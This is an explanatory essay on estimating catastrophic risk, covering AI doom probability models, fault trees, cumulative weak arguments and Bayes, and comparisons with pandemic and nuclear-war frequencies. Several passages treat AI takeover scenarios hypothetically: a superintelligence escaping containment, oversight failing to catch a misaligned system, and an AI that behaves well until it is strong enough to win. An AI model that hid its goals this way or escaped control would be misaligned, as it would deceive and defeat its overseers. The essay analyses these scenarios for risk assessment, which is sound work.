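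In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) questions whether one success is enough to prevent catastrophe. If AI progress stopped at a technical plateau, the accumulation route would remain possible because it doesn't require extremely powerful systems. She compares it to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank causing it. If one in ten technical plateaus ended this way, the moderate optimist's total risk would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%, because the 50% of futures with a plateau, previously counted as safe, would add five percentage points.

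Cappelen and colleagues answer that if AI could slowly cause extinction, it was powerful enough to threaten humanity, so the case wouldn't count as a technical plateau under their definition. This keeps the argument valid, but a stricter definition makes a plateau less likely, so a reader who accepts the answer should lower the first probability. They also concede that their model omits some disasters, such as a nuclear war between the United States and China over AI that happens before anyone has built a powerful system.

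In a separate commentary, *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that 50% is the wrong starting estimate for the chance that oversight succeeds, even for someone with no idea what will happen. Many of the best ways to control AI would use other AI, which works only if alignment has succeeded. If half of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI, then once alignment has failed the chance drops from 50% to 25%, and the risk of doom rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, though it is 50%. If some oversight methods depend on aligned AI, some on a successful ban and some on neither, and the three kinds are equally likely, the risk is 10.4%.

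As Grossi says, this doesn't change the formula. It shows how easily someone can write 50% in the last column without imagining the world it describes.

### Backups or requirements

Soares also reasons about what humanity needs to survive, but arrives at a risk above 90%. An example with four safeguards, each with an independent 50% chance of working, shows the difference. If any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, the probability of disaster is 6.25%, because all four must fail. If humanity needs all four, the probability is 93.75%, because one failure is enough. If it needs at least two or three, the probability falls in between.

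| Safeguards that must work | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 6.25% |
| At least two | 31.25% |
| At least three | 68.75% |
| All four | 93.75% |

The safeguards are equally reliable in every row. Optimists and pessimists could agree about how well each safeguard works and still disagree sharply about the danger, because optimists think one working safeguard is enough to prevent disaster, while pessimists think all of them must work.

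A safeguard may be a backup that prevents disaster when another fails, or it may be one of several that must all work. This is a question of fact, and the answer can differ from one safeguard to the next. A permanent worldwide ban on powerful AI would be a backup for alignment, because there would be no powerful AI to align. A ten-year ban would only buy time, and humanity would still need another safeguard afterwards. A test that reveals an AI's hidden plans is a backup for alignment if the company switches off any system that fails it. If the company might release the system anyway because a rival is close behind, humanity needs both the test and a cautious company.

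The two pictures can also be combined. Soares's three requirements (a workable strategic situation, solved alignment and a competent organisation) are roughly the conditions for the alignment story to come true. If each has a 46% chance of being met, as in the earlier example, alignment succeeds about 10% of the time. With that figure in the survival model and the other three stories left at 50%, the probability of doom is about 11%.

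To get from there to 90%, Soares has to think that the other stories would hardly ever prevent catastrophe. His list seems to assume that both plateaus have failed, because it is about what people do with early AGI. But if both plateaus fail and oversight still has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is only about 45%, so he must also think that people would very rarely detect and disable a misaligned AGI in time. This disagreement is more specific than whether AI risk is conjunctive or disjunctive, and research on how well people can monitor AI systems could inform it.

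### Do long chains make disaster look too unlikely?

Soares also reviewed Carlsmith's report, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He agrees that the risk of catastrophe by 2070 is at least 5%, but calls the number "much too low". A common objection to estimates like Carlsmith's is that the method makes them too low. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number for something that may be quite likely.

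People may underestimate the chance of disaster by judging each stage on its own and ignoring how the earlier stages would affect its likelihood. If three stages each look 40% likely when considered separately, multiplying them gives 6.4%. But if the first stage happens, the second may be 70% likely, and if both happen, the third may be 80% likely, which gives 22.4%. In Carlsmith's chain, if AI systems have already seized power on a damaging scale, the precautions people were relying on have failed, which is a reason to expect further failures.

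People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Six stages at 90% each multiply to 53%, while six at 80% multiply to 26%, so an estimator who cautiously writes 80% for each stage when the evidence supports 90% roughly halves the final probability. The stages may also describe only one way for the event to happen, in which case the product leaves out all the others.

Carlsmith and the survival model both use conditional estimates, which are the usual reply to this problem. They avoid the error of judging each stage on its own, provided that the estimator really imagines the earlier stages having happened. Grossi's point about oversight shows that people can follow the right formula and still put the wrong number into it. Conditional estimates also don't correct excessive caution or add missing paths, although Carlsmith only claimed to estimate one path.

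The number of stages can also affect the estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument slightly differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training. Splitting one step into two should not change the total probability, because the two new probabilities must multiply to the old one. If the old step had a probability of 60%, the new ones might both be about 77%. An estimator who gives each of them 60% reduces the total by two-fifths without any new evidence.

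Long chains can also favour pessimists, though, because they make whatever outcome is at the end look unlikely. Excessive caution about assigning high probabilities to each step makes Carlsmith too optimistic, because his chain ends in catastrophe. The same caution would make Soares too pessimistic, because his list of requirements ends in survival. An estimator could check for this habit by estimating both catastrophe and survival step by step. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps towards catastrophe, and 80% to each of six steps towards survival, gets 26% for each outcome. If these are the only possible outcomes, the two estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to only about 52%.

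### A fault tree with both kinds of step

Engineers who estimate the chance of an accident at a nuclear power plant draw a fault tree, with the accident at the top and its causes branching out below. They label a junction "and" if the causes below it must occur together, and "or" if one of them is enough, so the same tree can include both. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity.

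Just below the top, the tree looks like Carlsmith's chain. Six conditions have to hold together:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- somebody builds a "seed AI", meaning one that can start improving itself;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

The branch for building a seed AI looks more like one of Sotala's lists. Developers might design one from scratch, copy a human brain in software, or find some other way, and any of these would be enough. But to copy a brain, researchers would have to scan it in enough detail, turn the scan into a digital model, and run the model.

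Barrett and Baum don't put numbers on the tree, but some made-up ones show how it works. Let each of the three steps in copying a brain have a 50% chance, so that copying succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Let a new design have a 30% chance and other methods 5%. If these are independent, the probability that at least one produces a seed AI is

1 − (0.875 × 0.70 × 0.95) = 42%.

If each of the other five conditions has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the probability of catastrophe is about 7%. A proof that copying a brain is impossible would lower the probability of a seed AI to 33.5% and the probability of catastrophe to 5.6%. A proof that self-improvement can't lead to superintelligence would lower the probability of catastrophe to zero, at least for the kind in this tree. An objection to one AI scenario may therefore lower the estimated risk a lot or very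 little, depending on where in the tree it applies.

It isn't always obvious whether a junction should be labelled "and" or "or". Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's growth fail "or" if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, but their next sentence treats both failures as necessary. If each failure has an independent 50% chance, the first reading gives a 75% chance that containment fails and the second gives 25%. The second seems right, because a superintelligence can't escape if it never comes into being.

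Barrett and Baum leave two junctions on the safety of the AI's goals marked "AND/OR?" because nobody knows which label is correct. One of these joins four kinds of measure that developers could build in before the AI starts to improve itself: safe goals, goals that stay the same as it changes, openness to correction by its trainers, and anything else that might help. Openness to correction might be enough, since the trainers could then repair bad goals later. Or humanity might need all four, since safe goals are little use if they don't last. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of working, the probability of failure is 6.25% if any one is enough and 93.75% if all four are needed, as in the earlier example of the four safeguards. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each label. If the two are equally likely, the probability of failure is 50%, and finding out which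 is correct would move it up or down by almost 44 percentage points.

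## The view that weak arguments do not make a strong one

Some critics object to the 4% assigned to each route, before any calculation is done with it. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so the figure has to come from an argument. Arguments about the future of AI are easy to invent, and no experiment is likely to disprove one soon. People who worry about AI have been writing them for decades, so there are now a great many. On this view, the number of arguments reflects the effort put into writing them and is not evidence about AI.

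### Ten leaky buckets

Philosophers of religion had the same dispute much earlier. Some theologians admitted that the traditional proofs of God's existence fail as proofs, but thought they might still point towards God. Antony Flew, an English philosopher and critic of religious belief, rejected this in *God and Philosophy* (1966). He wrote that if one leaky bucket will not hold water, that is "no reason to think that ...". Alasdair MacIntyre had already written in 1959 that "three fallacious arguments are no better than one".

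The philosopher Richard Swinburne, in *The Existence of God* (second edition, 2004), quotes both men and replies with the example of a murder case. Blood on Smith's hands hardly makes it probable that he killed Mrs Jones, and neither does the fact that he stood to gain from her death or that he was near the scene. But the three facts together may well make it probable. Even in strict proofs, statements can prove together what none of them proves alone. "All students have long hair" doesn't prove that Smith has long hair, and neither does "Smith is a student", but the two together do.

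Flew was talking about failed proofs, and he seems to be right about them. Ten botched proofs that a number is prime give no reason to think that it is. But blood on a man's hands is a clue, because we would expect to see it more often if he were guilty than if he were innocent. Clues like this can add up, even though each leaves room for doubt.

An argument about AI that fails as a proof can still provide some evidence for its conclusion. Suppose someone argues that an AI must seek ever more power because power helps with nearly any goal. Svarc's example of a father looking after his children shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, but the usefulness of power may still make power-seeking more likely. This is a much weaker claim than the original, and anyone who relies on it should say so.

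Basil Mitchell, who held an Oxford chair in the philosophy of religion before Swinburne, defended cumulative cases without using probability. *Basil George Mitchell* (Brown, 2013) describes how he compared religious belief with disputes in history, science and literary criticism. Critics disagree, for example, about whether the poet Andrew Marvell was hostile to Oliver Cromwell. One of his poems seems to favour Cromwell, so critics who think Marvell was hostile have to read it as ironic. Their opponents can cite the poem, but have to admit that Marvell used irony elsewhere.

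This is a fair description of how people argue about complicated subjects. It also shows the danger that a critic who is free to call any awkward poem ironic can keep a theory going for a long time. Brown reports that one of Mitchell's former students noted that his criteria could look alarmingly loose.

### When evidence accumulates

Swinburne's version is stricter because it uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

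new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

Suppose a claim about AI starts with a probability of 1%, and five arguments for it each have a likelihood ratio of 2. If the arguments are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32. This raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 32 to 99, a probability of about 24%.

| The five arguments | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
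| Five independent arguments | 32 | 24% |
| One argument that five people restate | 2 | 2% |
| Arguments that people would have produced whether or not the claim was true | 1 | 1% |

The arguments must be independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. In each case, coming across one argument must not make the others more likely to turn up. Five articles that all draw on the same book fail this test, even if each uses its own examples.

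Swinburne distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion more probable than it was from arguments that make it more probable than not. Each of the five independent arguments raises the probability of its conclusion, but even together they don't make it more probable than not. Swinburne's own case for God ends at "more probable than not", and Gutenson (1997), in *What Swinburne Should Have Concluded*, says most readers find this "disappointingly bland". Few people would become believers because of a 24% chance that God exists, but almost anyone would be frightened by a 24% chance of catastrophe. Weak arguments can therefore matter in the AI debate without making disaster likely.

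The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. If each of the five likelihood ratios is 1.5, the probability rises to only 7%, but if each is 3, it rises to 71%. Few people could tell by reflection whether an argument about AI should get a ratio of 1.5 or 3. *An Analysis of Richard Swinburne's The Existence of God* (2010), from the atheist website Internet Infidels, makes this complaint about Swinburne's use of the theorem, comparing it to measuring the edge of a patch of fog with a micrometer. It also says that small errors build up in a long argument just as evidence does.

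### Ladders

Some arguments look like a pile of evidence but have a different structure. The philosopher Stephen Law, in *A 'cumulative case' for the existence of God*, describes a prosecution case made up of a motive, fibres from the accused man's clothes, an eyewitness and a confession to a cellmate. If the confession turns out to be fake, the other evidence may still be enough to convict.

A second prosecutor argues that somebody killed Johnson, that the killer was human, had two legs, spoke English and wore clothes, and finally that he was a man called McLatchie. Nearly all of these arguments are excellent, but if the last one is weak, the prosecutor has no case, because the others fit millions of people equally well. Law thinks many cases for God have the same structure. They argue for a necessary being, then for its power, personhood and intelligence, and only at the end for its goodness,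 so the earlier steps would support an evil god equally well.

Some people who predict an AI catastrophe argue convincingly that AI will become very capable, that companies will use it everywhere and that it will pursue goals, but less convincingly that it will wipe us out. The first three claims fit a future in which AI cures diseases about as well as one in which it kills everyone. They matter, since AI couldn't take over without being capable, but more evidence for them can't make up for a weak argument for the last claim.

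A sceptic made a cruder version of this objection in an online exchange in 2024. He had called most arguments for AI doom bad or weak. The bad ones, he said, were just lists of claims, and his example of a weak one was that AGI will be powerful and so might be bad. During the exchange he added a third kind, which assumes one unlikely path for the technology and then shows that this path ends badly. When an opponent gave him an argument with about ten parts, he replied that even if each part were 75% likely to be true, the whole would have almost no chance of being true, because 0.75 multiplied by itself ten times is about 5%.

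Multiplying the probabilities of the ten parts is right if the conclusion needs all of them to be true. If they are ten separate reasons for the same conclusion, they don't all have to be true. When those reasons are independent, the chance that at least seven of the ten hold up is 78%. The sceptic's opponent said that parts of the argument were alternatives, so the sceptic needed to show which parts depended on which before multiplying their probabilities. The sceptic also wanted any argument worth his time to fit into two sentences, but most true claims about complicated subjects would fail that test.

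### How people come by their arguments

A person can follow Bayes' theorem perfectly and still go wrong because of which arguments they happen to hear. Suppose there are five arguments for a claim and five against it, independent and equally strong. They cancel out, so a claim that started at 1% probability should stay there. Someone whose friends all believe the claim may hear only the five arguments for it and arrive at 24%. Thinking the question through alone doesn't solve this, because most people find it easier to come up with weak arguments for what they already believe than for the other side, though strong arguments are harder to produce on demand.

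If people come up with a weak argument mainly because they already believe its conclusion, the fact that they came up with it is hardly evidence for that conclusion. The facts they cite can still be evidence. A prosecutor's job is to look for signs of guilt, but if the defendant has blood on his hands, the jury can ask how often innocent people do. The number of exhibits alone should not persuade the jury. Similarly, a reader of a long list of AI arguments can check each fact in it and ignore the list's length.

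A long list of arguments may even count against its conclusion. People who have one strong argument usually use it, so someone who offers twenty weak ones probably doesn't have a strong one. In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out several arguments for working on AI safety and saw their growing number as a reason to worry about their quality. People who keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change may be looking for reasons to go on believing it.

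Early writing on AI risk often assumed that an AI would improve itself very quickly and take control before anybody could respond. Later writers put more weight on gradual loss of control, misuse and conflict. Tom Adamczewski traced this shift, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny.

But a change of reasons doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move. Geologists rightly rejected the forces he thought moved them, but half a century later, evidence from the sea floor convinced most geologists that the continents do move. An investigator who replaces a bad argument with a better one is reasoning well. Since there has never been an AI catastrophe to study, we should expect people to lack a decisive argument even if the danger is real.

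A better test is whether people's confidence drops between losing one argument and finding another. Someone who puts the risk at 24% because of five independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, should drop to 14% after losing one. Finding an equally strong replacement would justify returning to 24%. A person who stays at 24% throughout wasn't relying on the lost argument. Few people in the AI debate have recorded their estimates carefully enough for anyone to apply this test.

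### Sinick's defence of many weak arguments

In 2013, Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended relying on weak arguments. AI risk was one of the questions that had led him to change his method. He had tried to find a single strong argument for or against giving money to reduce the risk. Such an argument needed a premise about what kind of AI people would build by default, and his view of that changed whenever he saw new evidence. He noticed that some people's opinions on such questions held up better than his own, and came to think that they were relying on many largely independent weak arguments.

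Sinick's worked example was about university rather than AI. He claimed that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings on average, and gave six weak arguments, including that graduates in such subjects do earn more and that employers take the degree as a sign of intelligence. He then gave a rebuttal to each. If each rebuttal independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.5 to the sixth power, or just over 1.5%. Sinick put his confidence at about 90% rather than 98%, because some of the rebuttals overlapped (two mentioned lower grades).

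The calculation does not establish even that figure. The 1.5% is the chance that no argument survives, but a claim can be false even if a weak argument for it survives. Suppose that three of the six survive, the expected number, and that each has a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they multiply the odds by eight. That would raise a claim from even odds to 89%, close to Sinick's figure, but would raise a claim that started at 1% to only 7.5%. Sinick had begun by thinking his claim more likely than not. His method may therefore work well for ordinary claims about careers but still leave an extraordinary claim improbable.

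Sinick accepted that the method has a serious weakness. He thought that when careful people go wrong with it, the usual cause is a single selection effect behind all their evidence. He imagined an investor looking at a new company. The industry is growing, the investor's colleagues are enthusiastic, impressive people are joining the industry, and the company itself looks good. A financial bubble could explain all four of these apparent reasons to invest, including the investor's own good impression. Sinick therefore recommended using many weak arguments while also looking for a strong one.

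He also suggested reducing the problem by writing down four to eight predictions of what the world would be like if the claim were true, before looking at the evidence, and then checking them all. This makes it harder to forget the failures. Suppose that each of eight predictions has a 60% chance of coming true if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, and that six come true. Someone who initially gave the claim a 1% probability and counted only the six successes would raise it to 39%. Counting the two failures as well would bring it down to 17%.

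Sinick had said that, despite having strong arguments against the physicist Roger Penrose's unusual theory of consciousness, he now gave it some weight because great physicists are often right. Yudkowsky, one of the critics, thought it worrying to promote a method with an example in which it made Sinick more sympathetic to a false conclusion. He added that anyone could think of many weak arguments against Penrose too, and suspected that Sinick hadn't tried because he already had a strong one.

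Sinick answered that he was only hedging, as people do when they wear seat belts without expecting to crash. This seems right, since moving from a tiny probability to a slightly larger one can be reasonable even if the theory is false. But Yudkowsky is still right on his second point, that weak arguments are only useful if we look equally hard for them on both sides.

### Stories that nothing could refute

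The leaky-buckets objection doesn't apply to someone who relies on a single argument and thinks it is strong. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this, because their prediction of extinction rests on one argument about power. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize, therefore needed a different objection, and in 2025 they called such stories of doom unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them.

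This would be a serious fault. Suppose someone believes that a misaligned AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. They would then expect good behaviour from both a dangerous AI and a safe one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change their mind. They are like a critic who can read any poem praising Cromwell as ironic.

That position is consistent as long as they don't also count bad behaviour as support. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned, and they expect it to misbehave in a test 60% of the time if it is misaligned and 30% of the time if it isn't. They should raise their estimate to 33% if the system misbehaves and lower it to 12.5% if it behaves well. Someone who raises their estimate after bad behaviour but doesn't lower it after good behaviour is making a mistake, whether or not AI is dangerous.

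An unfalsifiable claim isn't necessarily false, though, and somebody who gave it a 4% chance before seeing any evidence should still give it 4%. The opposite claim, that vastly superhuman AI would be safe, is just as hard to test before such a system exists. We can also test parts of the story now, such as whether training gives systems goals that their developers didn't intend, and whether people notice. People who aren't worried may also choose their arguments to suit a conclusion, since the founders of an automation company, for example, have their own reasons to want the stories to be wrong.

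The charge most weakens claims of near-certainty. To go from 4% to 95%, a person needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 456, roughly what nine independent arguments with a ratio of 2 each would provide. Observations that would fit the theory whatever happened can't provide any of that evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their confidence comes from reasoning about goals and power rather than from observations. Their case would then depend entirely on whether that reasoning is sound, and they couldn't use the behaviour of today's systems to support it.

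### What the objection does to a list of routes

Flew's image of the leaky bucket supports the opposite conclusion when applied to routes to catastrophe. If the water is humanity's safety, each route is a leak, and ten small leaks are worse than one. A route adds to the risk as long as it has a real probability.

However, arguments for different routes can't be pooled. Internet Infidels make a related complaint that Swinburne's evidence supports at most the God he defines, and can't be credited to the God of any particular religion. Suppose five independent routes each have a 1% chance, which makes the chance of at least one 4.9%. If each route gains one argument with a likelihood ratio of 2, that total rises to about 9.5%. If a single route gains all five arguments, its own chance rises from 1% to 24%. Someone who hears one weak argument for each of five disasters, and is as convinced as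 if all five supported the same disaster, has overestimated the evidence.

The objection can also remove most of a total by lowering the probabilities assigned to individual routes. Some arguments give no reason to assign a route 4% rather than 0.1%. For example, "AI will be powerful, so it might be bad" would apply equally to any powerful technology. If 4% is justified for only one of the five routes in the original example, and the other four should be 0.1% each, the total falls from 18.5% to 4.4%.

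But the probability given to a route may already account for the weakness of the argument for it. Suppose a reader thinks the argument has a one-in-four chance of being sound, and would give the route a probability of 16% if it were sound and almost zero if it were not. The reader should then give the route a probability of about 4%. Lowering that figure because a critic points out that the argument is probably unsound would count the same weakness twice.

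## The view that nuclear war and pandemics should come first

Someone who distrusts the 4% figures can start with dangers that have already killed people. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, posted his own list, which began with the next pandemic, and said AI would be part of the solution.

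There is a good case for putting nuclear war and pandemics first. Pandemics have killed on a vast scale many times, so there is no doubt that they can. Nine countries own about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and false alarms have sent bomber crews to their aircraft. Scientists also understand how both dangers work. They can measure how a virus spreads and calculate what a warhead would do to a city, but they can't make similar estimates for a takeover by an AI system that nobody has built.

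A statistical argument supports the same preference. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1%, but analysts' guesses range from 0.1% to 10%. Anyone who ranks the dangers by these guesses will put the most exaggerated one at the top. Counting past events leaves less room for error, so a well-documented danger near the top of the list is more likely to belong there. This is a reason to lower an unusually high guess before comparing it with a measured frequency. It doesn't show that the AI figures are inflated, since a poor guess can also be too low.

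### Four centuries of epidemics

The Black Death killed 30% to 60% of Europeans, and the epidemics that followed Columbus killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, according to figures in *The Role of Indigenous Epidemic Folk Stories in Shaping Adaptive Disease-Related Behaviors*. Disasters like these show that disease can cause a global catastrophe, but they don't establish how often to expect one.

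Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated the frequency of extreme epidemics from 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and effective treatments ended many of them. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world population at the time. They had a usable death toll for only 182 epidemics, and knew or presumed that the toll was small for the rest.

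The intensities follow a curve with a "fat tail", which means that the probability falls slowly as epidemics become more severe. At the severe end, doubling the intensity lowers the probability by only about 40%. Marani and colleagues combined this curve with the number of new epidemics between 2000 and 2019 to estimate the average wait for an epidemic of a given intensity. The last column of the table converts each wait into a chance per century.

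| Epidemic at least as intense as | Deaths a year per 1,000 people | Average wait | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, from reported deaths | 0.33 | 59 years | 82% |
| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths | 2.63 | 209 years | 38% |
| The influenza of 1918–1920 | 5.7 | 400 years | 22% |

The paper's opening summary gives 38% as the chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. That figure is for the much worse event in the second row, which represents COVID-19 without lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine. Some modelling suggested that deaths in some countries would have been up to eight times higher without these measures. The calculation also assumes a lifetime of 100 years.

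The first row probably makes COVID-19 look milder than it was. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that 14.9 million more people had died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. Countries had reported only 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for those years. The higher figure is partly modelled, because many countries don't record every death, and it includes people who died because hospitals were full. That is about 7.5 million deaths a year, three times the rate that Marani and colleagues used. On their curve, an epidemic three times as intense is a little less than half as common, so the average wait would be roughly 125 years rather than 59.

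These waits depend on how often new diseases appear, and that rate has varied ninefold since 1600. Marani and colleagues think environmental change could triple it within decades. If it tripled, the wait for a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 would fall to 127 years, and the chance of one within a century would rise from 22% to about 55%. Better medicine would lengthen the waits, since the curve describes epidemics that no vaccine stopped.

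Even so, this is strong evidence that pandemics deserve attention. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would now kill about 46 million people a year, and if it lasted as long, it would exceed the 100 million deaths that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require for a global catastrophe. A 22% chance of such an epidemic in a century is higher than the 18.5% total for the five AI routes, and it comes from counting epidemics rather than from an invented example. But it is a chance of global catastrophe, and we can infer little from it about extinction.

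In an April 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve much further and estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population should now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, a chance of about 0.8% per century. The journal article, published that August, does not include this figure. To kill half of humanity in a year, a disease would have to be nearly 90 times as intense as the worst epidemic in the data, and nobody knows whether the curve keeps its shape at that intensity.

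### False alarms

Only one nuclear war has happened, in 1945, when a single country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. One war in about 80 years would suggest a rate of a little over 1% a year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, advise against using that figure, partly because the circumstances of 1945 can't recur and partly because the risk changes with international tensions. They collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the one in 1945 that did.

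Several of these began with a mistake. In 1979 a technician at NORAD, the North American air defence command, loaded a training tape of an attack into an operational computer. A faulty chip set off alerts the following year. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian forces like an incoming missile. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* describes an alarm in 1960, when an American warning system detected the rising moon and reported a missile attack with 99.9% certainty. It also describes the Goldsboro accident of 1961, in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs on board. According to a declassified report, a single low-voltage switch prevented a catastrophe.

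The incidents are well documented, but experts disagree about how close they came to war. According to one review cited by Baum and colleagues, many of them came quite close, while according to another, none has since 1945. Even the details can be uncertain. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov only helped to calm the captain down, and the crew never came close to firing. The Goldsboro bombs could have devastated part of North Carolina, but a war would have followed only if somebody had mistaken the explosion for an attack.

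A long list of incidents can be reassuring as well as frightening, because 59 of the 60 did not end in nuclear war. If each of the 59 had carried an independent 5% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been only about 5%. At 1% each, it would have been 55%, and at 0.1%, 94%. The record is therefore strong evidence against an average of 5% per incident, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

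### Nuclear war is also a sum of routes

Estimates of nuclear risk and the case for AI risk both add up lists of scenarios, although people who put nuclear war first sometimes criticize the AI case for this. Baum and Barrett drew the fault tree for superintelligence and used the same kind of diagram in their work with de Neufville on nuclear war.

The model has two main branches. In one, a state knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons, but feels threatened and decides to strike first. The threat may come from a conventional war it is fighting, a war between countries it supports, or a crisis without a war. Each can escalate deliberately or because leaders lose control, which makes six scenarios.

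In the other branch, a state wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack and "retaliates". Four scenarios start with a real explosion that isn't an act of war:

- a rogue military unit or a thief sets off a state's weapon;
- terrorists set off a bomb they built themselves;
- a country accidentally bombs itself;
- a country accidentally bombs somebody else.

Four more start with a false alarm, which may come from a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket, human error or faulty equipment. That makes fourteen routes altogether. In words, the formula for the total is

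nuclear wars a year = (serious threats a year × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs in an attack a year × chance that one leads to a launch).

The two parts tend to increase together because, in a crisis, leaders are more willing to strike first and officers are more likely to believe a false alarm. Several of the fourteen routes were open at once during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

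Baum and colleagues put no probabilities into the model because they thought any numbers would involve too much guesswork, but they explain how earlier researchers estimated single routes. Martin Hellman, an American engineer, studied a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. From only three historical events that could have started such a crisis, he estimated that these events occur at a rate of 0.06 a year and that a third of them lead to a crisis. The remaining two steps, from a crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, have never happened, so he gave each a range of 10% to 50%. Multiplying the four numbers gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The highest result is 25 times the lowest, entirely because of the ranges he gave the last two steps.

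Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled false alarms in the United States and Russia. They multiplied the rate of alarms by the chance that an alarm passes up through each stage of the military chain of command and leads to a launch order. A table in *Time to nuclear Armageddon* lists their result alongside Hellman's and other published estimates, including those of Carl Lundgren, of Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and of the Good Judgment Project, which runs forecasting tournaments. The table's last column assumes that the risk stays the same for 75 years.

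| Estimate | Chance of war in a year | Chance over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman (one kind of crisis) | 0.02% to 0.5% | 1.5% to 31% |
| Barrett and colleagues (false alarms only) | 0.0001% to 7% | 0.008% to over 99% |
| Lundgren | 1.4% | 65% |
| Good Judgment Project | 0.7% | 41% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 0.1% | 7% |

These estimates don't all describe the same event. The first two cover only some of the fourteen routes, so if they are right, the total risk is higher. The top of the range for false alarms, 7% a year, is too high to be a long-run average, because at that rate the world would almost certainly have had such a war by now. But 80 years without a second nuclear war would be 45% likely at 1% a year and 92% likely at 0.1%, so that record favors the lower rate by a factor of only about 2.

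An annual risk of 1%, which is within the range of these estimates, sounds small but compounds to about 53% over 75 years:

1 − 0.99⁷⁵ = 0.53.

If nuclear war has a 1% chance per year and an AI route has a 4% chance per century, nuclear war is far more likely, at about 63% over the century, though it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. A reader who sees only "1%" and "4%" may therefore get the ranking backwards.

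In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad warns against the opposite mistake of focusing on the total risk over a very long time when people can only affect the risk in a short part of it. If the annual risk of nuclear war is 1%, a treaty that removed it for one year would lower the 75-year risk only from 52.9% to 52.5%. The same is true of a one-year pause in a risk from AI, or any other risk that returns afterwards.

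### From war to famine

Hiroshima and Nagasaki show what one small nuclear bomb does to a city. Baum writes, in a paper on the difficulty of analysing nuclear war, that a war with hundreds of much larger bombs would be complex and "largely unprecedented". The worst effects might come from the smoke. In a "nuclear winter", burning cities send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, and crops fail around the world, including in countries that took no part in the war.

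Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the resulting famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They used a climate model to simulate the weather that would follow six possible amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. They then used models of crops and fisheries to estimate how much food would remain, and compared that with what people need to survive. In the mildest case, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons, about 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. Larger wars between the same countries could starve more than 2 billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion. These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people make only limited changes to how they farm and eat.

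Scientists disagree about the amount of soot. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the planet for long. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided on the subject.

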